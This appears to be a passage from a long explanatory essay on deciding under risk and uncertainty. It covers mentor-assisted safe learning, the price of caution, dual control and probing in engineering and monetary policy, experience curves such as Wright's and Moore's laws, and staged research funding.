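An agent that can learn only by trying things has no safe way to begin, because any untried action might turn out very well or end in disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore gives the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor might be a human driver who can take over from a self-driving car. The payoff of a step is the chance of getting through it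 without a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Their positive result needs two more assumptions. The first, "local generalization", is that using the mentor's advice for one situation in a different one adds risk at most proportional to the difference between them. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes did little harm.

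The agent then predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Good prediction keeps the agent's mistakes few, and similarity limits the risk that each mistake adds. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, so it may still be unsafe if the mentor is.

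Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions can permanently change which situations they face. The agent is compared with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows its own choices. An agent that falls into a trap is therefore still measured against a mentor who may have avoided it, even if the agent does the best it can from there. The agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor still goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

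But these shares can fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, and about 530,000 with ten. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They also leave learning from near misses to future work. Their example is someone who takes more care with food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning.

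### Declining to act, and what it costs

A mentor may not be available, so Liaw and Plaut instead let the agent abstain, which always gives a payoff of zero and teaches it nothing. If it acts, it follows an existing policy that works well in the most familiar situation. In their model, the payoff changes at most in proportion to the distance between situations, and each new situation is an independent draw from the same distribution.

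Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. The boundary limits how bad a mistake can be, so the agent can learn from partial failures without risking an unlimited loss. The boundary lies at a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds (about 14 for a million rounds), so an agent with more time to recover can explore further out.

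Refusing a risky trial also means giving up its possible benefits. The curiosity paper includes a story from the childhood of one of its authors, who wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. The ferry company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If it refuses the new engine when the chance of a bad one is 30%, it gives up an average of $250,000 a year.

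Liaw and Plaut put an upper limit on this loss. Since no gain exceeds 1, the agent loses at most 1 each time it abstains outside the boundary, and its total loss there is at most T times the chance of meeting such a situation. If the chance of a situation lying further away than r is 1/r, the agent abstains in about 7% of a million rounds. The share falls to zero as T grows, but slowly, and is still nearly 4% over a trillion rounds. The limit depends on gains having a ceiling. Someone who thinks a refused trial might have brought an enormous benefit would have to set that ceiling much higher, which would raise the possible loss from caution.

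In some cases, no rule does well. Suppose that all T situations lie at a distance of T from the familiar one. In one world, acting always gains 1. In another, acting even once loses an amount proportional to T. The agent can tell these worlds apart only by acting. If it always abstains, it forgoes a total gain of T in the first world, but if it ever acts, it risks a loss proportional to T in the second. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it is then best to abstain every time, and they call the forgone gains "the price of caution".

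Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in a simulated bandit (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). One arm gave 1 point 70% of the time, and the other did so 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. Ordinary Bayesian agents started with a specific probability of being in a risky world. A cautious agent left that probability unspecified and chose the arm with the best worst case.

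When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure it was in a safe one suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. But a Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the cautious one, so caution helped only by protecting against a wrong prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6 points, equivalent to playing the poorer arm 99 times. The Bayesian agent with the right prior had a median loss of 0.4 points. The median doesn't reflect the catastrophes it suffered in 1.5% of runs, but at 1,000 points each, these added only about 15 points to its average loss. The cautious agent therefore did worse in mostly safe worlds, at least when a catastrophe took away 1,000 points and the agent could keep playing afterwards.

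## Probing and caution in controlling an unknown system

Someone operating an unfamiliar machine has to decide how hard to push it. Engineers call this problem dual control, a name that goes back to the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum in 1960. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026), Feldbaum saw that the controller of an uncertain process must both steer it towards a goal and disturb it enough to find out how it responds, so that later steering improves.

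Every action on an unknown system explores and exploits to some degree, so the gambler's conflict between the two becomes a question of how strongly to act. Probing means acting more strongly to learn, and caution means acting more weakly because one does not yet know what the action will do.

### One dial, three settings

Suppose a technician wants to raise the temperature of a tank by 1 degree, using a dial with no markings. If she turns it by u, the temperature changes by

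y = bu + noise

She does not know b. Her best estimate is 1, with a variance of 1, which leaves about one chance in six that the dial works backwards. The noise averages zero and also has a variance of 1. The tank returns to its starting temperature before each new attempt. She wants to keep the squared miss, (y − 1)², as small as possible, and its expected value is

(u − 1)² + u² + 1

The first term is the miss she would expect if her estimate were right. The second comes from her uncertainty about b, and it grows with u because a bigger turn magnifies any error in the estimate. The third is the noise, which she cannot reduce.

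If she treats her best estimate as the truth, she makes a full turn, u = 1. This is called the certainty-equivalent choice. If she minimises the whole expression instead, she makes a half turn. She then expects to fall short of the target, but her expected squared miss drops from 2 to 1.5.

She also learns more about b from a larger turn, since her variance for b afterwards is 1/(1 + u²). To see what this learning is worth, suppose the first attempt is a trial, after which she must choose one setting for ten production runs.

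| First turn of the dial | Expected squared miss in the trial | Variance of b afterwards | Expected total over all 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.5 (cautious) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 16.4 |
| 1 (certainty-equivalent) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.2 |

The best first turn is about 0.9, so probing adds about 0.4 to the cautious half turn. If only one production run followed, the best first turn would be about 0.52. Even with ten runs, probing lowers the total by only about 1% compared with the half turn, because she also learns a fair amount from the half turn.

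### How caution can stop the learning

For an estimate m with variance v, the cautious setting is u = m/(m² + v), which shrinks towards zero as the estimate does. Suppose the technician makes her half turn and, by bad luck, the temperature falls by 1.75 degrees. Bayes' rule cuts her estimate to 0.1, with a variance of 0.8. If she remains cautious, she next turns the dial by about an eighth. That reduces the variance only from 0.80 to 0.79, so she has the same reason to make another tiny turn.

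If her estimate were exactly zero, the cautious technician would leave the dial alone and never find out what it does. The chemist who gave up her research also stopped learning, but only after weighing what more research might bring, whereas the technician never considers what she might learn.

Probing matters much more here. Suppose her estimate is zero, with a variance of 1, and there are ten production runs to come. If she leaves the dial alone, the expected total loss is 22. Turning it by about 1.25 in the trial reduces that by 12%, to 19.4. She can turn it in either direction, since she doesn't know which way it works. The trial itself will probably go worse than if she had done nothing.

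In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) simulated a two-step problem, with 10,000 runs for each method. When the control's estimated effect was zero, four of the five practical methods made no first move, at an average cost of 24.10. The best first move reduced the cost to 17.60. In the six other cases, where the estimate was not zero, a method that allowed for present uncertainty but not for future learning came within half a percent of the best policy's cost in five cases and within 5% in the sixth.

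### Why engineers settle for approximations

Dynamic programming solves the dual control problem in principle. It starts with the last period, when nothing learned can improve a later choice, and finds the best action for every belief the controller might hold by then. It then works backwards through the earlier periods, where the value of an action includes the value of the beliefs it is likely to lead to.

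The problem is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. Two numbers, a mean and a variance, describe what the technician thinks about b. If she were also unsure where the temperature would settle with the dial at zero, she would need five: two means, two variances and a covariance. Wieland solved a problem of this kind in the 1990s, in *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*. A simplified version with four numbers required a grid of about 1.9 million beliefs and took almost two days on a workstation. A version with all five took 15 days. Computers are much faster now, but six unknowns would require 27 numbers, and ten possible values for each would give 10²⁷ combinations. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) still describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general.

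Engineers therefore use simpler controllers, which differ in how they treat future information. A feedback controller, in Bar-Shalom and Tse's terminology, uses every measurement so far but chooses each action as if no more were coming. A closed-loop controller takes future measurements into account. If its actions can make those measurements more informative, it can also plan to learn more.

Expecting to learn, as distinct from trying to learn, can make the first action weaker. In an example from *Linear Decision with Experimentation* (MacRae, 1972), a policymaker has four periods in which to offset a steady upward push of 3.5, and estimates that each unit of policy removes 0.5. Ignoring uncertainty, she would start with 7 units. With a variance of 0.5 for the policy's effect, a cautious policymaker who ignored future learning would start with 4.0 units, and one who planned for it would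 start with only 3.1. The planner holds back because she will soon know more even without a deliberate experiment, and can act more strongly then. With a variance of 2, the planner starts with more than the cautious policymaker, 1.9 units compared with 1.6, because the effect is so uncertain that some active learning is worthwhile immediately.

Bar-Shalom and Tse built an approximate closed-loop controller that splits the expected cost of an action into three parts: the cost if the estimates were exact, a caution part that rises with the size of the action, and a probing part that falls with it because a larger action leaves less uncertainty for later decisions. The controller picks the action with the lowest total. In one of their cases, it chose 1.33 instead of the certainty-equivalent 2.53, so caution outweighed probing. The method could handle a 20-period problem with six unknowns in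 about 45 seconds on a 1970s mainframe.

### Should a central bank experiment?

A central bank faces a similar problem to the technician's when it sets an interest rate, because it doesn't know exactly how strongly inflation or unemployment will respond. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out the case for caution in a single decision, and the technician's half turn follows the same logic. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes a blunt version from Alan Blinder, an economist and former central banker, who said the bank should work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less".

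Brainard's model had only one decision, so learning had no value in it. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, added later periods and found that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty is large. According to Wieland, Prescott's best policy differed little from the short-sighted one unless the data were too weak to show that the policy had any effect.

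Wieland obtained much larger gains by adding a second unknown. Suppose a policymaker wants y to be zero and thinks that either y = 4 − x or y = x − 1, apart from noise. She should set x to 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. If she thinks the two are equally likely and looks only one period ahead, she chooses 2.5. But both formulas give y = 1.5 at that setting, so she can't learn which is right and keeps missing the target by 1.5 on average, like the seller who settled on an uninformative price. An optimal experimenter moves away from 2.5 to find out which formula holds.

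When the slope and the intercept can both take any value, there are many such traps. Wieland simulated 1,000 histories in which the right setting was 4. After 20 periods, 11% of short-sighted policymakers were still more than 1 unit away from it, compared with 0.8% of patient experimenters. Experimentation reduced the total discounted loss by 31%. When using the control carried a penalty, as many as 38% of short-sighted policymakers were still that far off after 20 periods, compared with 3% of experimenters.

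Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, found far smaller gains. They imagined an American policymaker in the early 1960s who was unsure which of two models was true. In one, named after Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, planned inflation lowers unemployment. In the other, named after Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does. Both models fitted the data from 1948 to 1963 about equally well.

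One study compared a policymaker who experimented on purpose with one who updated his beliefs but made each decision as if those beliefs would never change again. Experimenting shortened the median time to near certainty by about 10%, or two years. When the policymaker started with even odds that Lucas was right, unemployment started at its natural rate, and Lucas was in fact right, the median fell from 93 quarters to 87. The overall values of the two policies were too close to tell apart on a graph.

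Cogley and colleagues attribute this mainly to natural experiments. Random shocks to inflation provided evidence about which model was right, whatever the policymaker intended. His ordinary attempts to reduce unemployment also changed inflation, which provided more evidence. In Wieland's model, only the policymaker's own choices moved the control, so she would have learned little without deliberate experiments and had more to gain from them.

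The gain was also small partly because the main calibration gave inflation only a tenth of the weight of unemployment. Where Lucas was right, average inflation over ten years was up to 38% higher without experiments, and with equal weights the gain from experimenting was considerably larger. The policymaker also had only two models to choose between, each with known parameters. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that broader doubts would make the problem harder.

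Blinder and Lucas both opposed experimenting on an economy. Blinder thought nobody should do it "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates", and Lucas wrote that large social experiments are "best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues suggest the two may have doubted whether either model was right, or whether anyone could design a good experiment. A badly designed experiment can be worse than none. Even under the best policy in their model, experiments were mild and opportunistic. The policymaker tried out more stimulus when unemployment was already high and there was most reason to want it anyway.

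Probing also does not usually remove the need for caution. Wieland's *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* (1998) found that the best policy was still typically less aggressive than one that ignored uncertainty. The exceptions came when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to target. In those conditions, a cautious bank has little reason to move its interest rate, so it learns little. Svensson (2003), commenting on later work by Beck and Wieland, notes that Ellison and Valla found, in a different kind of model, that the experimenting bank should be the most cautious of all.

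In 2002 Beck and Wieland let the effect of policy drift over time, so that old evidence could go out of date. Amman and Kendrick (2014), in *Comparison of policy functions from optimal learning and adaptive control frameworks*, compared one of Beck and Wieland's solutions with one from an approximate method descended from Bar-Shalom and Tse's. The two solutions were close when the economy was far from its target. Near the target, Beck and Wieland's called for stronger action, and Amman and Kendrick could not yet explain why. The model had only one control and one unknown, but the two methods still gave different answers about how much to probe in the region where probing matters most.

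### Probing within limits

A controller can perform tolerably well yet collect data that don't reveal its mistakes. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) describes this problem in a standard engineering setting. Suppose a machine's next position is a times its present position plus b times the control, plus noise, and the controller always sets the control to minus the position. The data then reveal only a − b. Under this rule, a machine with a = 1 and b = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.5 and b = 1, although the best control for each is different.

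Deliberately varying the control helps distinguish between models of the machine that would otherwise fit the data equally well. With good exploration, the total extra loss compared with a controller designed with full knowledge of the machine grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the running time. Running four times as long then doubles the total extra loss and halves the average per unit of time.

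Varying a robot's control to learn how it responds may send it into a wall. Many dual controllers reward the robot for exploring, and an engineer sets the size of the reward. According to *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), too large a reward makes the mission inefficient, too small a reward suppresses exploration, and most such designs do not guarantee safety. The framework allows the robot to explore only when its planner can prove that the detour is safe, beneficial and within a set budget. The proof relies on known limits on the error in the robot's model. Without them, the planner cannot rule out a failure severe enough to make the trial pointless.

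### When probing gains too little

The certainty-equivalent action is sometimes optimal. A pilot may know how her boat responds to the rudder but see its position only through a noisy radar. Steering doesn't change the radar's accuracy, so she has nothing to gain from probing. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that, for linear systems with squared costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control cannot change the accuracy of later estimates. Corva reports that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" half and gave a counterexample, in which the control does affect accuracy but certainty equivalence is still optimal.

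*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) identifies a case in which an action produces information that makes no difference to the expected future cost.

If the radar becomes less accurate with distance, the pilot can gain information by choosing whether to move. In Corva's example, the pilot learns more by staying at the starting point, where the noise variance is 1, than by moving two units away, where it is 5. A reading taken at the start gives about three times as much information.

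Noise can also make probing futile. If the variance of the noise in the technician's tank were 100 instead of 1, a full turn would reduce her variance for b only from 1 to 0.99. She would need about a hundred full turns to learn as much as she did from one when the noise variance was 1.

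## Experience curves: does knowledge come from production or from time?

Unlike the technician, who ran her trial to learn, manufacturers usually make things to sell, but they often learn along the way. An aircraft maker's thousandth plane costs far less to build than its first. Economists call this fall in cost learning by doing. If the knowledge comes from production, a firm that stops producing also stops learning. But if it grows with time, through science and progress in other industries, the firm can wait and produce more cheaply later.

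### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published the best-known rule in 1936. He proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built so far:

c(Z) = c₁Z^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Z is accumulated output and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The saving per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the same formula to magnets and lasers for commercial fusion plants, which do not yet exist.

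Suppose a company's first machine costs $1 million and its learning rate is 20%, so b is about 0.32. The second machine costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000, the eighth $512,000 and the thousandth about $108,000. The first 20% saving takes one extra machine, but after the thousandth machine, another 20% saving takes a thousand more.

The formula doesn't explain why costs fall. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three possible explanations for it.

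### Arrow's model

In the 1950s Robert Solow and other economists showed that growth depended heavily on technological progress, which they modelled as arriving with time. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, compares this to Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow proposed a model in which progress comes from experience, measured by an economy's total past investment. In this model, each new machine embodies what its builders knew at the time, so it needs less labour than older machines, which never improve. Knowledge is a by-product of investment, and progress stops if investment stops.

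Firms then invest too little, because others share the benefit of what they learn. Suppose an industry on the cost curve above has built 1,000 machines and will build 1,000 more. If one firm builds an extra machine now, every later machine is one step further down the curve, and the next thousand together cost about $21,600 less. If the extra machine costs $108,000 and is worth only $95,000 to the firm, the firm won't build it, even though the total benefit would be $116,600, ignoring interest.

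Governments use this argument to subsidise young industries until they can compete. It works only if production causes the fall in cost.

### Two explanations for the same data

Economists also use Moore's law in a general form, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

c = c₀e^(−mt)

Suppose accumulated output grows at a constant rate too, so that Z = Z₀e^(gt). Then t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g, and putting this into the cost formula gives

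c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g, an equivalence Sahal pointed out in 1979. While output grows exponentially, the two laws fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

The two explanations predict different costs when the pace of production changes. Suppose accumulated output has been doubling every three years, and cost has fallen by 20% with each doubling, or about 7% a year. The table shows the cost six years from now as a share of today's.

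| Next six years | If cost depends on accumulated output | If cost depends on time |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows as before | 64% | 64% |
| Production stops | 100% | 64% |
| Accumulated output doubles every year | 26% | 64% |

William Nordhaus objected in 2014 that cause and effect may also run the other way, because lower prices lead people to buy more. Suppose that cost falls by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and price falls with it. Demand grows by 5% a year on its own, and by another 1% for every 1% fall in price. Output then grows by 8% a year while cost falls by 3%. A researcher who compares the two will find a b of 3/8 and report a learning rate of 23%, even though none of the fall in cost came from production experience.

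Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and output fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Accumulated output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and annual output had rarely fallen by much, so the data offered little evidence about what happens when production shrinks. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that when one law missed, the other usually missed in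 the same direction.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a finding that Moore's law held even for technologies in which the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This supports the view that knowledge comes from time. But patents are a loose measure of effort, and people were still putting some effort into these technologies.

Solar power may eventually provide a better test. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law puts the cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law puts it at $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for replacing fossil fuels. Even this gap is small compared with the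 uncertainty in the forecasts, and Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the choice between the two laws open.

### Evidence from a war

To separate the effect of output from the effect of time, researchers need production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Military orders surged and then dropped according to what the fighting required, with little regard to price. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling.

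Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first tracks monthly labour hours per unit in 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 products, and the third tracks prices in military contracts. They estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with accumulated output and how much with a steady time trend. The table shows their estimates as learning rates.

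| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. If that split held elsewhere, a halt in production would roughly halve the rate at which costs fall. The result is firmest for labour hours. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when they let each series have its own time trend, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result. The estimates also depend on guesses about how much each factory had produced before the war, but under plausible guesses the share due to time stayed below about 70%.

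"Time" in these estimates covers everything that did not depend on a product's own output, including research and knowledge from other industries. The maker of one armoured car benefited from waiting partly because the rest of the economy kept working. Countries may benefit from others' work in the same way. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that when a country's costs for installing solar panels are unusually high or low, they drift back towards the world average over five to seven years, and they think this is probably because countries learn from one another. If so, a country that built nothing could expect its costs to fall as others built, but it would lose that source of learning if every country stopped.

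"Experience" is just as broad, since firms that produce more may also spend more on research. Lafond and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of production from those of research. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve significantly before anyone sells them. Laboratory work must account for much of that early progress.

### What happens inside a factory

Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War, were long the classic case of learning by doing. Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour to build its first, and 48 days and 475,000 hours to build its last. In 1965, Leonard Rapping attributed such gains to experience and found that calendar time had no significant additional effect.

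Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found another explanation in the archives. Earlier studies had measured a yard's capital by its number of building berths, which hardly changed. But Calship's first two rounds of investment, which paid for the original yard, were only a third of its eventual total. Later investment bought bigger cranes and more welding equipment, so the yard's machinery grew as its count of finished ships rose. The first ships also took longer because the yard was still under construction.

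Thompson argued that the large investments followed new orders. This was a reply to the objection that managers might have known what to buy only because they had already built ships, which would make experience the source of the gain after all. On 16 January 1942, for instance, Calship won a contract for another 109 ships, and the government approved $2.8 million for its facilities the same day. The 1997 draft attributed almost none of this yard's gain to learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, Thompson's published 2001 article concluded that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning by doing and that most of the gain came from capital.

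Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, tracked nearly 200,000 cars built at one plant over a year, starting just after the company had redesigned both the model and the production process. The plant's equipment stayed essentially the same during that year. Defects started at about 70 per car and fell by more than 80% in eight weeks, which is too fast for general scientific progress to explain. NBER's summary of the study, *Learning by Doing* (2012), reports that defects halved with each tenfold increase in accumulated output, which works out to a 19% fall per doubling.

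A second shift started seven weeks after the first and had fewer defects than the first shift almost from the beginning, after only a week of watching. Absences also made little difference. Levitt and colleagues infer that the plant had stored most of its knowledge in its equipment and organisation rather than in individual workers. In their view, experience gives managers an opportunity to find and fix problems but does not itself raise efficiency.

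The knowledge was also partly specific to the product. When the plant introduced a new version of the car, that version had far more defects at first, and defects in the existing versions rose as well.

### Forgetting

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of aircraft production, rejects the assumption in Wright's formula that experience lasts for ever. A firm's costs did not always fall as its accumulated output rose. A model fitted the data better if past experience lost value over time and only part of it carried over to the next generation of aircraft.

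One can include this by letting a fraction δ of experience survive each month, while that month's output Q adds to it:

Z(t) = δZ(t − 1) + Q(t)

Suppose a firm with a 20% learning rate forgets 5% of its experience a month. If it stops production for a year, it loses 46% of its experience, and its costs rise by about 22%.

It is uncertain how much firms forget. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better records to re-examine wartime shipyards and found rates of forgetting much lower than earlier estimates, and possibly zero. When Lafond and colleagues added forgetting to their wartime estimates, the fit improved only slightly.

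### When experience does not cut costs

Costs sometimes rise with experience, which economists call negative learning. The best-known example is nuclear construction in France, which built dozens of reactors to standard designs under a single state-owned utility. Arnulf Grubler estimated in 2010 that the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of capacity roughly tripled from the earliest reactors to the latest.

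Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque replied in 2015, using construction costs that the French national auditor had since published, and found a smaller cost increase. Later reactors did cost more, but the increase coincided with the move to larger designs, and costs fell as the builders repeated reactors of the same size and type. In this account, the builders learned from each design and then lost part of the gain by changing it, much as the car plant did when it added a new version.

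Wind power shows a similar split. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, including installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. They suggest that turbines have grown larger and harder to install, which has cancelled out the savings from installers' experience. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and both panels and installation have become about 12% cheaper a year. If these trends in wind power continue, its cost will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

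### Learning to make it cheaply and learning whether it is safe

Cost curves can hide both gains and losses in safety. Part of the rising cost of reactors may have paid for extra safety, but on a cost curve it looks like a failure to learn. Liberty ships became cheaper partly because they were built less safely. According to Thompson's 1997 draft, yards paid workers extra for speed, and poor supervision and bad welding left more than a tenth of the fleet with fractures, some of them disastrous. Ships built with less labour were more likely to fracture.

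The yards had much better information about cost than about fractures. They sent the government an invoice for each ship every fifteen days, while cracks appeared later, at sea. A firm can also learn about quality from production if it measures quality. The car plant tracked hundreds of operations on every vehicle, and cars with more recorded defects later cost it more in warranty repairs.

Such checks catch only the faults that engineers know to look for and that show up on the assembly line. Rare failures in use are harder to learn about. After building 100 ships, a shipyard can estimate the cost of the next one well. But if one ship in a thousand will break in two, there is a 90% chance that none of those hundred will.

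## Research in stages

A firm can often divide a project into stages so that it learns something important before spending much. If a shipyard instead builds a hundred ships before finding out whether they crack, it will already have spent most of the money.

Suppose a project costs 15 and has a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100. If the firm has to pay the whole cost at once, it loses 5 on average. Now suppose the work has two stages. The first costs 2, and 20% of projects pass it. The second costs 13, and half of the projects that reach it succeed. The total cost and the overall chance of success are the same as before, but the firm can now stop after the first stage, and the project is worth

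−2 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 − 13) = 5.4

The firm saves 13 when the project fails early, which happens in 80% of cases. The average saving of 10.4 turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 5.4.

The order of the stages matters too. If the firm ran the expensive stage first, with the same pass rates, it would lose 4 on average. The first stage is also worth paying for only if it rejects enough projects. If it never rejects one that would have succeeded, its pass rate must be below about 62%.

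### When to start and when to stop

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, work out a general rule for a firm that pays for a project as it goes, receives the benefit only at the end, and can quit at any time. At each point the firm expects the finished project to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and expects to spend a further C to finish it. As the work proceeds, the firm revises μ up or down and σ shrinks. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution and that σ falls in proportion to C. The firm should then continue if

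C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normal variable with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least μ. It rises with both μ and σ, so a firm should accept a lower expected benefit when it is more uncertain. The table shows the cutoff when the remaining cost is 10.

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
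|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

In the last row, the firm should continue even if it expects the finished project to be worth less than nothing, like a new process that costs more to run than the old one. It would never finish the project in that state, but it is paying to find out whether the prospects will improve, and it can quit if they don't. The decision doesn't depend on money the firm has already spent.

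If the firm can choose the order of the stages, it should begin with those that provide the most information per dollar. In Roberts and Weitzman's example of a new aircraft, wind-tunnel tests on small models remove much of the uncertainty for a small part of the total cost. For a large project of this kind, the firm should be lenient at first about continuing, then apply a stricter standard as the remaining stages provide less information per dollar. The rule assumes that beliefs change gradually, so it doesn't cover research in which a single result can transform the project's prospects.

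### Which option to investigate first

Firms often have several ways to solve a problem and will use only one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a company looking for a cheaper production method. Research on a technology called alpha costs 15, takes one period, and leads to a saving of either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Research on omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of leading to a saving of 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7.

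The company should nonetheless start with omega. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available.

Weitzman's rule gives each option a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would make a searcher indifferent between taking it and investigating the option with that reward to fall back on. For an immediate result, it is the value of z that solves

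cost = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where x is the uncertain reward. Allowing for delay and interest, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56. The searcher investigates the option with the highest price first, and stops once her best result exceeds the reservation price of every option she has not investigated. The two boxes in the section on bandit problems followed the same rule.

Results below the reservation price don't affect the order of search, because the searcher can discard them. This is reasonable if a bad result costs only the research budget. Weitzman notes, however, that one can adapt the formula to an investigation that may cause a catastrophic accident, which would end the search and wipe out every reward. Suppose a test costs 10 and has a 50% chance of finding a prize of 100. Its reservation price is 80 if it is safe, but only 50 if it carries a 20% chance of an accident.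 A searcher who already has a reward of 60 should therefore run the safe test but not the dangerous one.

The rule assumes that the options are independent, that the searcher cannot abandon an investigation halfway, and that she cannot adopt an option without investigating it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops the last assumption and finds that the best order of investigation and the best time to stop may both change.

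### Costs that work reveals and costs that time reveals

In Roberts and Weitzman's model, uncertainty about costs makes no difference, because a firm learns nothing about its remaining costs from what it has already spent. Robert Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* examines projects in which the firm does learn about costs. He distinguishes technical uncertainty, about how much work a project needs, from input-cost uncertainty, about prices and regulations (see the first section).

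In his example of technical uncertainty, a firm spends $1 on a first phase. There is a 50% chance that this completes the project, which is then worth $2.80. Otherwise, the firm needs a second phase costing $4. It can't learn by waiting whether it will need the second phase. If it committed to finishing, its expected cost would be $3, more than the completed project is worth. But it can quit if it needs the second phase, so starting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40.

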